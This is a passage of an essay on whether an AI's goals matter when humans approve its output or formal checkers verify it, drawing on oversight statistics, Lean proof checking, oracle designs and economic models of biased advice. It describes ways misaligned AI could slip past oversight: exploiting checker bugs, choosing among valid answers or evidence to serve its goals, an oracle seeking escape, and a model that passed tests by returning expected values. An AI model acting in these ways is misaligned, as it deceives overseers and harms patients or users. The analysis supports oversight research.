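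In April 2026 a new panel rejected that reasoning and quashed the conviction. According to its summary, *Benjamin Field and The King* (2026), a secret intention that Farquhar should die did not change the act of drinking or make Farquhar's decision uninformed. Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case* reports that the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the prosecution's appeal, holding that the trial judge had misdirected the jury on causation. Field now faces a retrial.

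The 2026 ruling suggests that a hidden goal alone wouldn't make the doctor's decision uninformed. If she knows what drug A does and how it compares with the alternatives, the model's reason for recommending it hardly matters. The defender is right about this case because a bad motive wouldn't change how well the drug works.

The swimmer's case is different because the false promise makes the swim more dangerous than he thinks. If the AI's output states that drug A is safe for a patient with weak kidneys, and it isn't, the doctor is in the swimmer's position. She may also be badly informed if the output is accurate but leaves out a better drug she has never heard of. When she relies on the AI for information, her decision is informed only if the output is accurate and complete enough, and the AI's goals can affect both. Anyone who uses the rule to show that those goals are irrelevant has to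 assume that they haven't distorted the output.

Responsibility is also different from safety. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law* (2001), Honoré explains that these "breaks" are limits on how far responsibility extends, not physical discontinuities in the course of events. He defends such limits partly because they let people regard their successes and failures as their own. Without them, a student's exam result would be equally the achievement of the parents, the teacher and whoever paid the fees. This is a good reason to hold the doctor responsible for her prescriptions, but holding her responsible does not make a harmful prescription less harmful to the patient. Honoré also notes that the law often holds people responsible for harm done by others whom they advised, deceived or misinformed.

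The rule does match how people ordinarily think. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers finds support in experimental psychology for the two principles that Hart and Honoré emphasised: people pick out abnormal events and free choices as causes. That may be part of the irrelevance claim's appeal, since the doctor's choice is the most visible choice in the story.

### Cases in which the person can't see what matters

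Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), a response to Holden Karnofsky, describes an oracle that recommends a DNA sequence and says it will produce a protein that cures cancer. Asked why, the oracle gives an explanation that nobody can verify, because people can't work out for themselves how the protein will fold. They can read the sequence and are free to refuse it, but they don't understand it and have no independent information about it, so they can only decide whether to trust the oracle.

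The example understates people's ability to check an AI's output. A laboratory can make the protein, examine its shape and test it on cells before anyone gives it to a patient, and software that predicts protein shapes now provides another check. But people mostly find the problems they think to test for. Yudkowsky also admitted that he had tried to work out exactly what people gain when a human has to approve an AI's suggestion, and had not made much progress.

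A driver following a navigation app in an unfamiliar city can see when the road ends in a river and will refuse to drive on, but she can't tell when another route would be three minutes faster. Suppose the app's developers have tuned it to send cars past a particular burger restaurant. Every instruction looks ordinary, so she has no reason to refuse, though she easily could. If a million trips a day each took three minutes longer, the detours would add up to 50,000 hours of driving a day. A local taxi driver would probably notice within a week, because he knows the city independently of the app.

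Programmers often don't read the relevant information in front of them. When someone runs a script that a model wrote, the computer carries out the model's instructions, and the only human decision is to start it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command, which puts a person back between output and action. It did so by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began to give the job to an automated checker on most plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands through without asking. Many of these rules cover any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. These users decided to allow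 commands before the model had written them.

Even careful reading can fail if nobody sees the whole plan. At a hypothetical hospital, the board must approve any purchase above £10,000. Over a year, a model recommends forty purchases of £9,000 each to different managers. Every manager reads the recommendation, understands it and reasonably agrees. By December the hospital has spent £360,000 and can't operate without one supplier, though no manager considered or approved that dependence.

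A hospital can get into this position by accident, with no AI involved. A model whose training had rewarded that supplier's sales would lead it there more reliably. The managers' approvals would protect the hospital only if somebody also reviewed the forty purchases together.

### How closely people check

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's August 2026 post. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in the year, gave the figure as 93 percent. These rates don't prove that people are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless.

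Anthropic reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. About 17 percent refused it early in a session, compared with about 5 percent of those who had seen 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

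There are reasons to expect real users to do somewhat better. The testers were working in a practice environment and had none of their own files to lose. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was making the automated checker the default. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half, and these commands were undisguised and clearly dangerous. In the hospital from the first section, where one in a hundred plans served the model's goal and doctors caught 99 percent of those, one bad plan a year got through. At the testers' catch rate, 86 would. Doctors may well do much better, but a hospital would have to measure how much.

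People seem to engage more when they have a larger decision to make. Claude Code sometimes presents a whole plan for approval, and Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Part of the gap is surely taste, since users can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. But even then, they are comparing the plan with the approach they prefer.

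Overreliance also appears outside programming. Gurney, Miller and Pynadath, in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (2023), asked 400 people to find the best of 576 combinations of settings on two dials. Participants learned a combination's score only by trying it. They did two rounds alone and two with an AI helper that controlled one dial, but they always decided when to stop and which combination to submit. Some participants trusted the helper too much and got worse results, particularly when the researchers presented the scores as losses to reduce instead of points to gain. The AI was the same in both conditions, so how well a person supervises an AI can depend on how the task describes success.

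*Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the online psychology magazine *In-Mind*, reviews evidence that people can trust automated advice too much or too little. In older studies, faulty advice led experienced pilots into dangerous decisions in a flight simulator, and flawed software led radiologists to miss cancers. In newer studies, people often override systems that perform better than they do. In one lung cancer study, experienced radiologists made the right diagnosis about 60 percent of the time and an AI system 80 percent. Across many such tasks, people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

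People can both trust bad advice and reject good advice, because both errors come from failing to tell when the system is wrong. A doctor is a useful filter only if she rejects the model's bad plans more often than its good ones, so overruling it at random is no better than always agreeing.

The newer studies don't justify having doctors simply defer to the AI. An AI that is 80 percent accurate could make scattered errors, or its errors could all favour the same drug. If they all favour one drug, a doctor who knows this can correct for it, and her corrections may help more than her average accuracy suggests.

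In-Mind recommends that systems show whether their confidence is low, medium or high, and tell users which kinds of cases they handle badly. This should help with honest mistakes. It is less reliable when a system's own goal shapes its output, because the goal could shape the confidence rating too.

Information from elsewhere doesn't have this weakness, especially if the doctor gathers it before she sees the advice. She could write down her own plan before opening the model's. Doing this for every patient would use up most of the time the model saves, but she could do it for a random sample, much as Armstrong proposed for oracles. If 1 percent of 10,000 plans a year favour the wrong drug, a sample of 500 would contain about five of them. That might be enough to start an investigation, though many of the other 95 could already have reached patients.

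## When the source's goals do not matter because the answer can be checked

A doctor who compares the model's plan with her own still has to judge which is better, but a computer can check a mathematical proof without any information about who wrote it or why. Proofs are the strongest case for the claim that an AI's goals are irrelevant.

An answer is checkable if people can establish that it is correct without trusting its source. For example, anyone can check the claim that 8,051 is 83 times 97 by multiplying the two numbers, and the result doesn't depend on who supplied them. Finding the factors takes longer than checking them, so it can be useful to ask even a source that nobody trusts.

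### How a proof checker works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Thomas Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers generally do the checking because there are so many steps. Many mathematicians use Lean, a programming language and proof checker, for this.

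A number *n* is even if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = 2*k*. To prove that the square of every even number is even, a source therefore has to supply a formula that turns any such *k* into a whole number that is half of *n*². The formula 2*k*² works, because *n*² = 4*k*² = 2 × 2*k*². If the source supplies *k*² instead, the checker can't match 4*k*² with 2*k*² and rejects the proof.

The part of Lean that checks proofs is called the kernel. Other software can suggest steps or write the whole proof, and if it makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the result. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) credits the computer scientist Robin Milner with a way to protect a kernel from the rest of a program. Milner designed a programming language in which only the rules of inference could create theorems.

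*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) proposed combining mathematical software with theorem provers as a practical starting point for research on safe oracles. At the time, writing a formal proof was often harder than doing the mathematics. AI can now write the formal proofs as well.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof. One of the solutions with a Lean proof proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable gets one of a fixed number of colours, and each rule links two variables so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. It states that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some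 colouring satisfies nearly every rule from puzzles in which every colouring breaks nearly every rule. An NP-hard problem is, roughly, at least as hard as thousands of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes her first reactions to the paper. She compared it to something written by a person on psychedelics and found it impossible to read without an AI's help. Aaronson writes that almost none of the released proofs appeared to have been understood by any human yet. A doctor given a treatment plan that hard to understand could only trust it or refuse it, but the mathematicians had a Lean certificate, which allowed the result to be checked without anyone understanding the proof.

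Seven weeks later, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about many-sided shapes called polyhedra. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, and you can get from any corner to any other by walking along at most three edges. The conjecture was that for every polyhedron, the number of edges needed is at most some fixed polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, reports believing the result without looking at the proof, because it had a Lean certificate.

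It is reasonable to use an AI's answer without knowing the AI's goals if the answer can be checked. Suppose training had somehow given a model the goal of discrediting the simplex method, a standard algorithm that in its textbook form walks along the edges of polyhedra. The polyhedra on which that walk is very long would still exist.

The record so far supports this confidence. In November, Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. The certificates may not explain the whole difference, since the certified results may have been easier or cleaner from the start. But OpenAI makes the same distinction in a warning quoted by Fortnow (2026) in *OpenAI Math Collection*: "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

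### What the certificate covers

When an AI writes a formal proof, people can ignore its goals if the formal statement means what they intended, the checker accepts only valid proofs, and they use nothing else in the output.

The statement to be proved is easiest to get right when the source doesn't write it. With Lean's *Comparator*, a program for judging proofs from untrusted sources, the person asking writes the statement in one file and the source puts its proof in another. Comparator accepts the proof only if the statements in the two files match, the proof passes the kernel's check, and it uses only permitted assumptions. Comparator's instructions warn against compiling the source's file beforehand, because a hostile file could alter the statement.

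A carelessly written question can still let a useless answer through. Comparator's documentation gives the example of someone who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is true. They leave a blank for the answer and ask for a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to whatever fills it. They expect "true" or "false", but a source can write "the Riemann hypothesis" in the blank and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator's developers therefore require another verifier, possibly a human, for questions with blanks.

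Reading the statement carefully is still far less work than reading the proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's models produced in November ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean. The statement and the definitions it depends on are much shorter, and a person can study them without knowing anything about the models.

The kernel doesn't check the English text that comes with a formal proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, with the written proof and found that the two arguments don't correspond. A theorem can be true even if the paper explains it wrongly, so an engineer who borrows a technique from the paper is relying on unchecked output. Huiberts likewise passes on an AI's remark that the smallest polyhedron in the Hirsch construction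 has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Her reason for believing the theorem doesn't apply to that number, though little depends on it.

Checkers also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof, written with AI help, of the Collatz conjecture, which is that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but the disproof was wrong. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. It also got past an outdated version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug there. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

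The source's goals matter again if the checker has flaws. An honest mistake will rarely involve the one case that the checker's programmers forgot. But a process that tries many proofs and keeps whatever Lean accepts will eventually find that case, especially when the statement is false and has no valid proof. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws, though he sees no sign that this has happened with the Riemann proof.

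Lean's developers fixed the bug an hour after receiving the report. In October, De Moura (2026) announced four additional kernels in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them under heavy human supervision, and also wrote a proof of its consistency, which the official kernel checked. The irrelevance claim applies well here, because people can use a checker written by an AI without trusting the AI. They still have to trust the official kernel and the compiler that turns the new one into a running program. Paulson is sceptical of extra checkers and knows of no case where one caught an error that the main kernel had missed. De Moura points out that the false disproof needed two different bugs to succeed. Each additional kernel makes it harder for a false proof to pass, provided users keep all the kernels up to date.

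### Choosing among 1,024 valid answers

Suppose a hospital wants control software for its infusion pumps and lists every requirement it can think of. An AI could write 1,024 different programs that provably meet them all, and it delivers one. Choosing one program out of 1,024 takes 10 bits of information (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and the AI supplies all 10 because the checker would have accepted any of the programs.

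The value of those ten bits depends on how the programs differ. If the programs' scores for how well they serve the AI's goal follow a bell curve, the best of the 1,024 will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The hospital may also care about a quality it forgot to specify, such as how easily nurses can spot a wrong setting. If that quality also follows a bell curve and has a correlation of *ρ* with the AI's scores, the chosen program will on average be 3.2*ρ* standard deviations better in that quality than a typical one. If *ρ* is zero, the hospital loses nothing on average. If *ρ* is −0.5, it gets a program that is on average 1.6 standard deviations worse than typical, which means that about 95 percent of the valid programs would have made wrong settings easier to spot.

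The hospital should add a requirement about wrong settings, but there will be other requirements it hasn't thought of. It could ask for several programs and pick one at random, which works if it has all 1,024. If the AI writes only ten, the AI has already chosen those ten. The hospital could also insist on the shortest valid program, but then the AI would have to prove that no shorter one exists. The number of valid programs can also be far larger than 1,024. If the requirements leave open a hundred independent yes-or-no choices, there are 2¹⁰⁰ valid versions.

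For theorems, it mostly doesn't matter which valid proof the source chooses. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the Hirsch conjecture is true can throw away the proof once Lean has accepted it, because any other valid proof would have told her the same thing. But the source still controls whether she gets a proof at all. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems. Nothing suggests that the model withheld a proof, but no checker could have detected it if it had.

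### A list of allowed answers

If the danger is in the source's freedom to choose, one response is to leave it very little. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, work out how to do this under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and has the goal of escaping, and there is at least one message that would get it released. (Their paper's other design, the counterfactual oracle, earns rewards only when nobody reads its answer.)

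In the low-bandwidth design, people write a list *L* of answers that they are confident are safe, and the oracle can only pick from the list. For example, *L* might contain 32 companies, and the question might be whose shares will do best next week. At the end of the week people give the oracle the reward

*R* = (|*L*| − *r*) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r* is the rank of the one it picked. Picking the best company earns 1, the second best 30/31, and the worst nothing.

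The oracle's only goal must be the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several answers, each safe to read alone.

Using a fresh oracle for each answer doesn't necessarily help. Suppose people are confident that any message of five bits or fewer is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half is safe by itself, but people will read the two together, and nobody has established that all 1,024 combinations are safe. If people can judge the answer only once they have both halves, each oracle can do better by contributing half of a message that gets both oracles released. If people can verify the first half by itself, they can reward the first oracle and shut it down before they ask the second, which removes that incentive.

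The list limits what an oracle with a bad goal can do, but the oracle's goals still matter. The list cannot ensure that the oracle cares only about its current reward, so developers would have to achieve that through training. An oracle that cared about something else could, for instance, name a company on the list because it wanted people to buy the shares. The investors would then lose money even though nobody had let the oracle out of its box.

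### Safeguards outside the model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that safety should depend mainly on safeguards outside the model. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketing department from a fraudster, so it makes more sense to put defences against phishing in email filters than in the model. They also want people to keep control of AI through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on access. In their view, an AI would have to prove reliable in less critical work long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions.

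This is good advice for preventing fraud, because the model lacks the information it would need to refuse. It is less reassuring when the model's own goal is the problem. If training has selected plans because they look good to doctors, the model will do well in any trial that depends on doctors' ratings. Outside safeguards work best when they measure what people actually want, as Lean does.

*Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes a system built on a similar idea, which sales staff used for about two years to get figures from a company database. A language model helped them phrase the question. The system then matched the question to one of a few thousand templates that people had written in advance, or declined to answer if none fitted. It showed the user the matching template in ordinary language and asked for confirmation. Once the user confirmed, a fixed program without any AI computed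 the figure, so the model could influence the question but could not make up a number.

The question the model led people to ask could still have mattered. Suppose a hospital used such a system and had 12 free beds at midnight but only 3 at seven in the morning. A model with the goal of making the ward look quiet could suggest asking about midnight, and the database would return the correct number. Choosing one of a few thousand templates is a choice of 11 or 12 bits, even before anyone fills in the ward and the date. Wu acknowledges that users may confirm a question carelessly, and that a mistake in a template would go unnoticed.

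Wu also extends the rule from figures to actions, so that a component that can make things up may propose an action but never determine which one the system carries out. Wu has not built such a system and offers the extension as a hypothesis. In a hospital, the model would propose drug A, the doctor would confirm it, and ordinary software would send exactly that prescription to the pharmacy. This valuable safeguard would prevent the model from changing the dose after the doctor signs, but it would not improve her judgement about what to sign.

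### Which questions people can check

Proofs are the most checkable answers, followed by software. Most programs have no formal proof, so programmers test them. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years, so testers try a sample. If the source has access to the sample, it can write a program that passes the tests but fails on other inputs, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes did by returning the tests' expected values.

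A formal proof is better than testing, but it covers only the properties somebody wrote down and the code they included. Programmers used Lean to prove a ZIP library correct. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* reports that automated testing still found a way to make the library's archive reader fail, and a memory bug in Lean's own supporting software that a 156-byte file could trigger.

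Medical advice is much harder to check. If a patient recovers on drug A, nobody can see what would have happened on drug B. If 80 percent of patients recover on the better drug and 75 percent on the other, a trial would need about 1,100 patients in each group to show the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. Such a trial is feasible for a common drug, but not for a treatment plan that a model wrote for one person.

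Strategic advice is even harder to check, because a company merges with its rival only once and there is no comparison group. With political advice, people also disagree about what a good result would be, so they can't agree on a statement to check.

A defender of the irrelevance claim can fairly reply that hard questions have checkable parts. A doctor can recalculate a dose and look up whether two drugs interact. For research funding, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest paying for both the project an oracle picks and another drawn at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its pick does. A hospital could compare treatments in the same way if it had enough similar patients. These checks leave the source less room to pursue its own goals, but they won't reveal a better drug that the treatment plan leaves out.

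Usage data suggest that most requests to chatbots are not for proofs or programs. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified messages from consumer accounts up to mid-2025. Only 4.2 percent were about computer programming, while practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80 percent. These figures are old and leave out business accounts and coding agents, so they probably understate how much AI output people can test. The categories also don't cleanly separate answers people can check from those they can't, since a train time counts as information and anyone can check it at the station.

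## How an adviser's goals affect the outcome when only the listener acts

A doctor who can't check an AI's advice has to decide how much weight to give it, and knowing the AI's goals helps her decide. Economists have studied this situation with a simple mathematical model in which an adviser knows the truth but can only talk, and a listener acts. They call this communication "cheap talk" because the adviser can say anything without penalty and the listener can't verify it.

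*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that an adviser whose goals differ from the listener's will in effect tell her only which of several intervals contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected some mistakes in the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, but the theorem was right.

### Low, middle and high

Suppose the best dose of a drug for a patient is between 0 and 100 milligrams, and the doctor considers every value equally likely. The hospital's AI adviser knows the best dose, but its goal is a dose 5 milligrams higher. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best dose is ω and the doctor gives *a*. The doctor's loss is (*a* − ω)², and the adviser's loss is (*a* − ω − *b*)². The adviser's bias, *b*, is the distance between its preferred action and the best action for the listener. Here *b* is 0.05, and both the doctor and the adviser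 know it.

The model can't credibly report an exact dose. If the doctor believed its numbers, it would report 45 when the best dose is 40. She knows this and would subtract 5. The model would then do better to report 50, she would subtract 10, and so on without end.

Vaguer reports can be credible. Suppose "low" means a best dose below 13.3 milligrams, "middle" means one between 13.3 and 46.7, and "high" means anything above that. The doctor gives the midpoint of the reported range, which is 6.7, 30 or 73.3. If the best dose is 10, the model's preferred dose is 15. Reporting "low" leads to a dose 8.3 below that, while reporting "middle" leads to one 15 above it. The model therefore does best by truthfully reporting "low", because even the smallest lie would raise the dose too far.

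The cut-offs have to fall exactly where the model doesn't care which of two messages it sends. At 13.3 it wants a dose of 18.3, halfway between 6.7 and 30. This condition makes each interval longer than the one before it by 4*b*. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out the resulting formula for the length of the first of *N* intervals:

ℓ₁ = (1 − 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*) / *N*.

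The length has to be positive, so the number of credible messages is at most the largest whole number *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. If *b* is 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so there can be at most three credible messages. If *b* is 0.25 or more, the expression is at least 1 for two messages, so the adviser can't credibly tell the listener anything.

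The doctor's expected loss is the sum of the cubed interval lengths divided by 12, which comes to 0.0159. Without advice she would give everyone 50 milligrams and lose 0.0833, and with a fully honest adviser she would lose nothing. Her typical error (the square root of the expected loss, converted to milligrams) is 12.6 milligrams with this adviser and 28.9 without one.

These figures are the best that the two sides can reach. If the doctor ignores every message, the model gains nothing by making its messages informative, so that outcome is also stable. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides expect to do best in the outcome with the most different messages. In that outcome, the listener does better the closer the adviser's preferences are to her own.

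Averaged over patients, this doctor's doses are exactly right, so the model doesn't fool her into prescribing more overall. In that sense she rejects output that would serve the model's goals against her own, as the third premise of the irrelevance claim requires. But she still gives worse doses than she would with an unbiased adviser, because she can't get the exact number from a biased one. The bias also hurts the model, whose expected loss is 0.0184, compared with 0.0025 if it could commit to honesty.

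A defender of the irrelevance claim can reply that the listener is still much better off than she would be without the model. More generally, a listener who reasons perfectly and knows the adviser's goals can't expect to do worse than she would alone, because she can always ignore what she hears. If "safe" means "no worse than having no AI", this is a real argument that the adviser's goals don't affect safety, but it depends heavily on what the listener knows and how well she reasons.

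### How language models play the game

Hasani Balyani and colleagues also tried the game on eight language models. They gave each model the true number, a bias and the payoff rule, and collected 39,569 messages. Unless they got hints about the theory, the models mostly announced the true number plus their bias. For example, if the true number was 0.40 and the bias was 0.12, the message would be 0.52. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

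A listener who knows the adviser's bias can subtract it and recover the truth. One who takes the adviser's number at face value has a loss of *b*², or 0.0144 for a bias of 0.12. That is still less than the 0.0352 a shrewd listener would lose with a strategic adviser, who could credibly send only two messages at that bias.

This is encouraging, but the researchers assigned the bias in a prompt, so the experiment isn't evidence about goals that a model acquires in training. The listener was also a statistical procedure that had already learned how each model's messages related to the truth. Vagueness only hurts an adviser facing such a listener. Some models could be vague in the way the theory predicts. When the researchers told them how many intervals to expect under the theory, the strongest model named a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues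 acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness helps the adviser.

### Letting the adviser decide

The doctor could also let the model set the dose. The model would then use all its information but give 5 milligrams too much every time, so her loss would be *b*². In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002), the listener does better by delegating the decision than by listening and then deciding, provided the conflict of interest isn't too large compared with the listener's uncertainty. The doctor's losses for three biases are as follows.

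| Bias of the adviser | Credible messages | Cost if the listener decides with advice | Cost if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | none that inform | 0.0833 | 0.09 |

For biases between 1/12 and 1/4, when two messages are credible, the listener's expected loss is 1/48 + *b*² if she decides with advice and *b*² if she hands the decision to the adviser, so handing it over is always better by 1/48. Above 1/4, her loss from deciding stays at 0.0833, and the loss from handing over the decision exceeds this once the bias passes about 0.289. In this model, keeping the decision protects the listener only when the bias is large, and it does so because she ignores the adviser.

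Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically makes the person in charge worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A doctor who only approves or rejects a model's prescriptions has roughly that kind of veto.

Connecting a model to the pharmacy based on this table would be rash, because the bias in the table is known and the same for every patient, and the worst outcome is a wrong dose. An AI that can act may be able to do much more than choose doses. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) distinguishes delegating particular tasks, which can be sensible even if the AI's values differ somewhat from the user's, from being willing to delegate any decision, which requires near-perfect alignment.

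The table supports the weaker claim that leaving the decision to a human limits the damage. When the listener decides, her loss never exceeds 0.0833. If an adviser with a bias of 1 decided instead, her loss would be 1, twelve times as much. But the adviser's goals still matter when she decides, because her loss rises with the adviser's bias up to a bias of 0.25.

### Persuasion without lies

An adviser made to tell the truth can still influence the listener by choosing what evidence the listener sees. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI, warns that a system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the right to sign off.

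Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how much an adviser can achieve when only the listener acts. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, but he must by law report the full result. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

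If she had no evidence, the judge would acquit everyone and be right about 70 defendants in 100. A perfect investigation would let her convict the 30 guilty ones and be right every time. The prosecutor instead chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, and it clears the other 40. An incriminated defendant is therefore guilty with a probability of one half, which is just enough for the judge to convict. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when she is indifferent, but a very slightly more accurate investigation would give her a positive reason to.)

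The judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that 70 are innocent. She is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits. That makes 70 correct verdicts, the same number she would have reached without the evidence. The prosecutor never lied, and the judge made no mistake in her reasoning. A prosecutor who wanted correct verdicts would have run the perfect investigation, so the 30 wrong verdicts are due to his goal.

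The judge does no worse than she would without the evidence, but the change might matter to the defendants, because she now imprisons 30 innocent people instead of freeing 30 guilty ones. The same could happen to a hospital's patients. Suppose a model that aims to sell a drug chooses a diagnostic test that flags every patient who needs the drug and 30 of the 70 who don't. The doctor would be right as often as without the test, but 30 healthy people would take the drug.

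A stricter judge convicts fewer innocent people. If she requires 90 percent certainty, the prosecutor can get at most about 33 convictions per 100 defendants, and about 3 of those convicted are innocent. But a judge with that standard considers a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so by that measure she has again gained nothing from the evidence.

The judge could gain a lot by committing in advance to convict only on conclusive evidence. Ambiguous tests then wouldn't help the prosecutor win a conviction, so his best choice would be the perfect investigation. Similarly, a hospital could announce what evidence it will accept before a model starts to gather any. The rule is hard to keep, because a judge who thinks a defendant is 80 percent likely to be guilty will want to convict, and a prosecutor who expects her to give in won't investigate further. Conclusive tests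 may also not exist.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends this kind of persuasion to a misaligned AI and many yes-or-no questions. The AI knows the answers and wants the human to guess "yes" as often as possible, while the human wants to guess correctly. If the questions are statistically independent, the human gains nothing from the AI, just as the judge gained nothing from the prosecutor. If they are related, she can gain something, because evidence about one question also gives her information about others. But when the AI chooses the evidence that suits it best, it can at most halve her errors. A doctor who would be right about seven patients in ten on her own would be right about at most eight and a half on average with this AI's help. If the AI shared her goal, it would tell her the answers and she would be right about all ten.

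### When the listener misjudges the adviser

The doctor and the judge both knew exactly what their adviser wanted, but people seem to be worse at judging what an AI wants. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), participants made economic choices, such as ones about risk or sharing money. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose for a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

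Participants also tended to expect the model to choose as they would themselves. People projected their preferences onto other people to a similar extent. Those with more experience of AI didn't make noticeably better predictions. He and colleagues point out that GPT-4o is an old model and that newer ones may behave more as people expect. They think people's tendency to project their own preferences is likely to last longer, since it doesn't depend on what the AI chooses.

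In the dosing example, misplaced trust does little harm when the bias is small. If the model's bias is 0.05 but the doctor believes it has none, she loses about 0.0025, less than she would if she knew the bias and the model responded strategically. But if the bias is 0.4, she loses about 0.12 by taking the model at its word. (The loss is less than 0.16 because a report above 100 milligrams would reveal the bias.) That is more than the 0.0833 she would lose with no adviser, so she lacks the protection against doing worse that a fully informed listener has.

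Knowing an adviser's incentives may not be enough to protect a listener from biased advice. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites earlier research on credulity, in which listeners who know the sender's incentives still give biased messages too much weight.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a decision maker who doesn't know whether an AI is trying to help or hurt. She knows that a risky treatment works for 40 percent of patients. She scores 1 for treating someone who benefits, −1 for treating someone who doesn't, and 0 for not treating. Without the AI, she treats nobody and scores 0.

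She then tells the AI about an attribute that 40 percent of patients have and asks how it relates to the treatment's success. Suppose the patients with the attribute are exactly the ones who benefit. An AI that wants to help reports this, and her average score is 0.4. A hostile AI can report that the treatment works for two-thirds of the patients without the attribute and none of those with it. Since two-thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, the report is consistent with everything she knows. She treats the patients without the attribute, none of whom benefit, and her average score is −0.6. If these were the only two possibilities, the AI would be worth consulting only if the chance that it was hostile was below 40 percent.

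She can reduce the risk by telling the AI less. If only 25 percent of patients need treatment, she could give it an attribute that singles out just 1 percent of them. The AI can't then claim that most of the other 99 percent need treatment, because that would contradict the overall figure. It can therefore cause wrong treatment for at most 1 percent of patients. But a helpful AI can then improve treatment for only that 1 percent, so how much to tell the AI depends on how likely it is to have bad goals.

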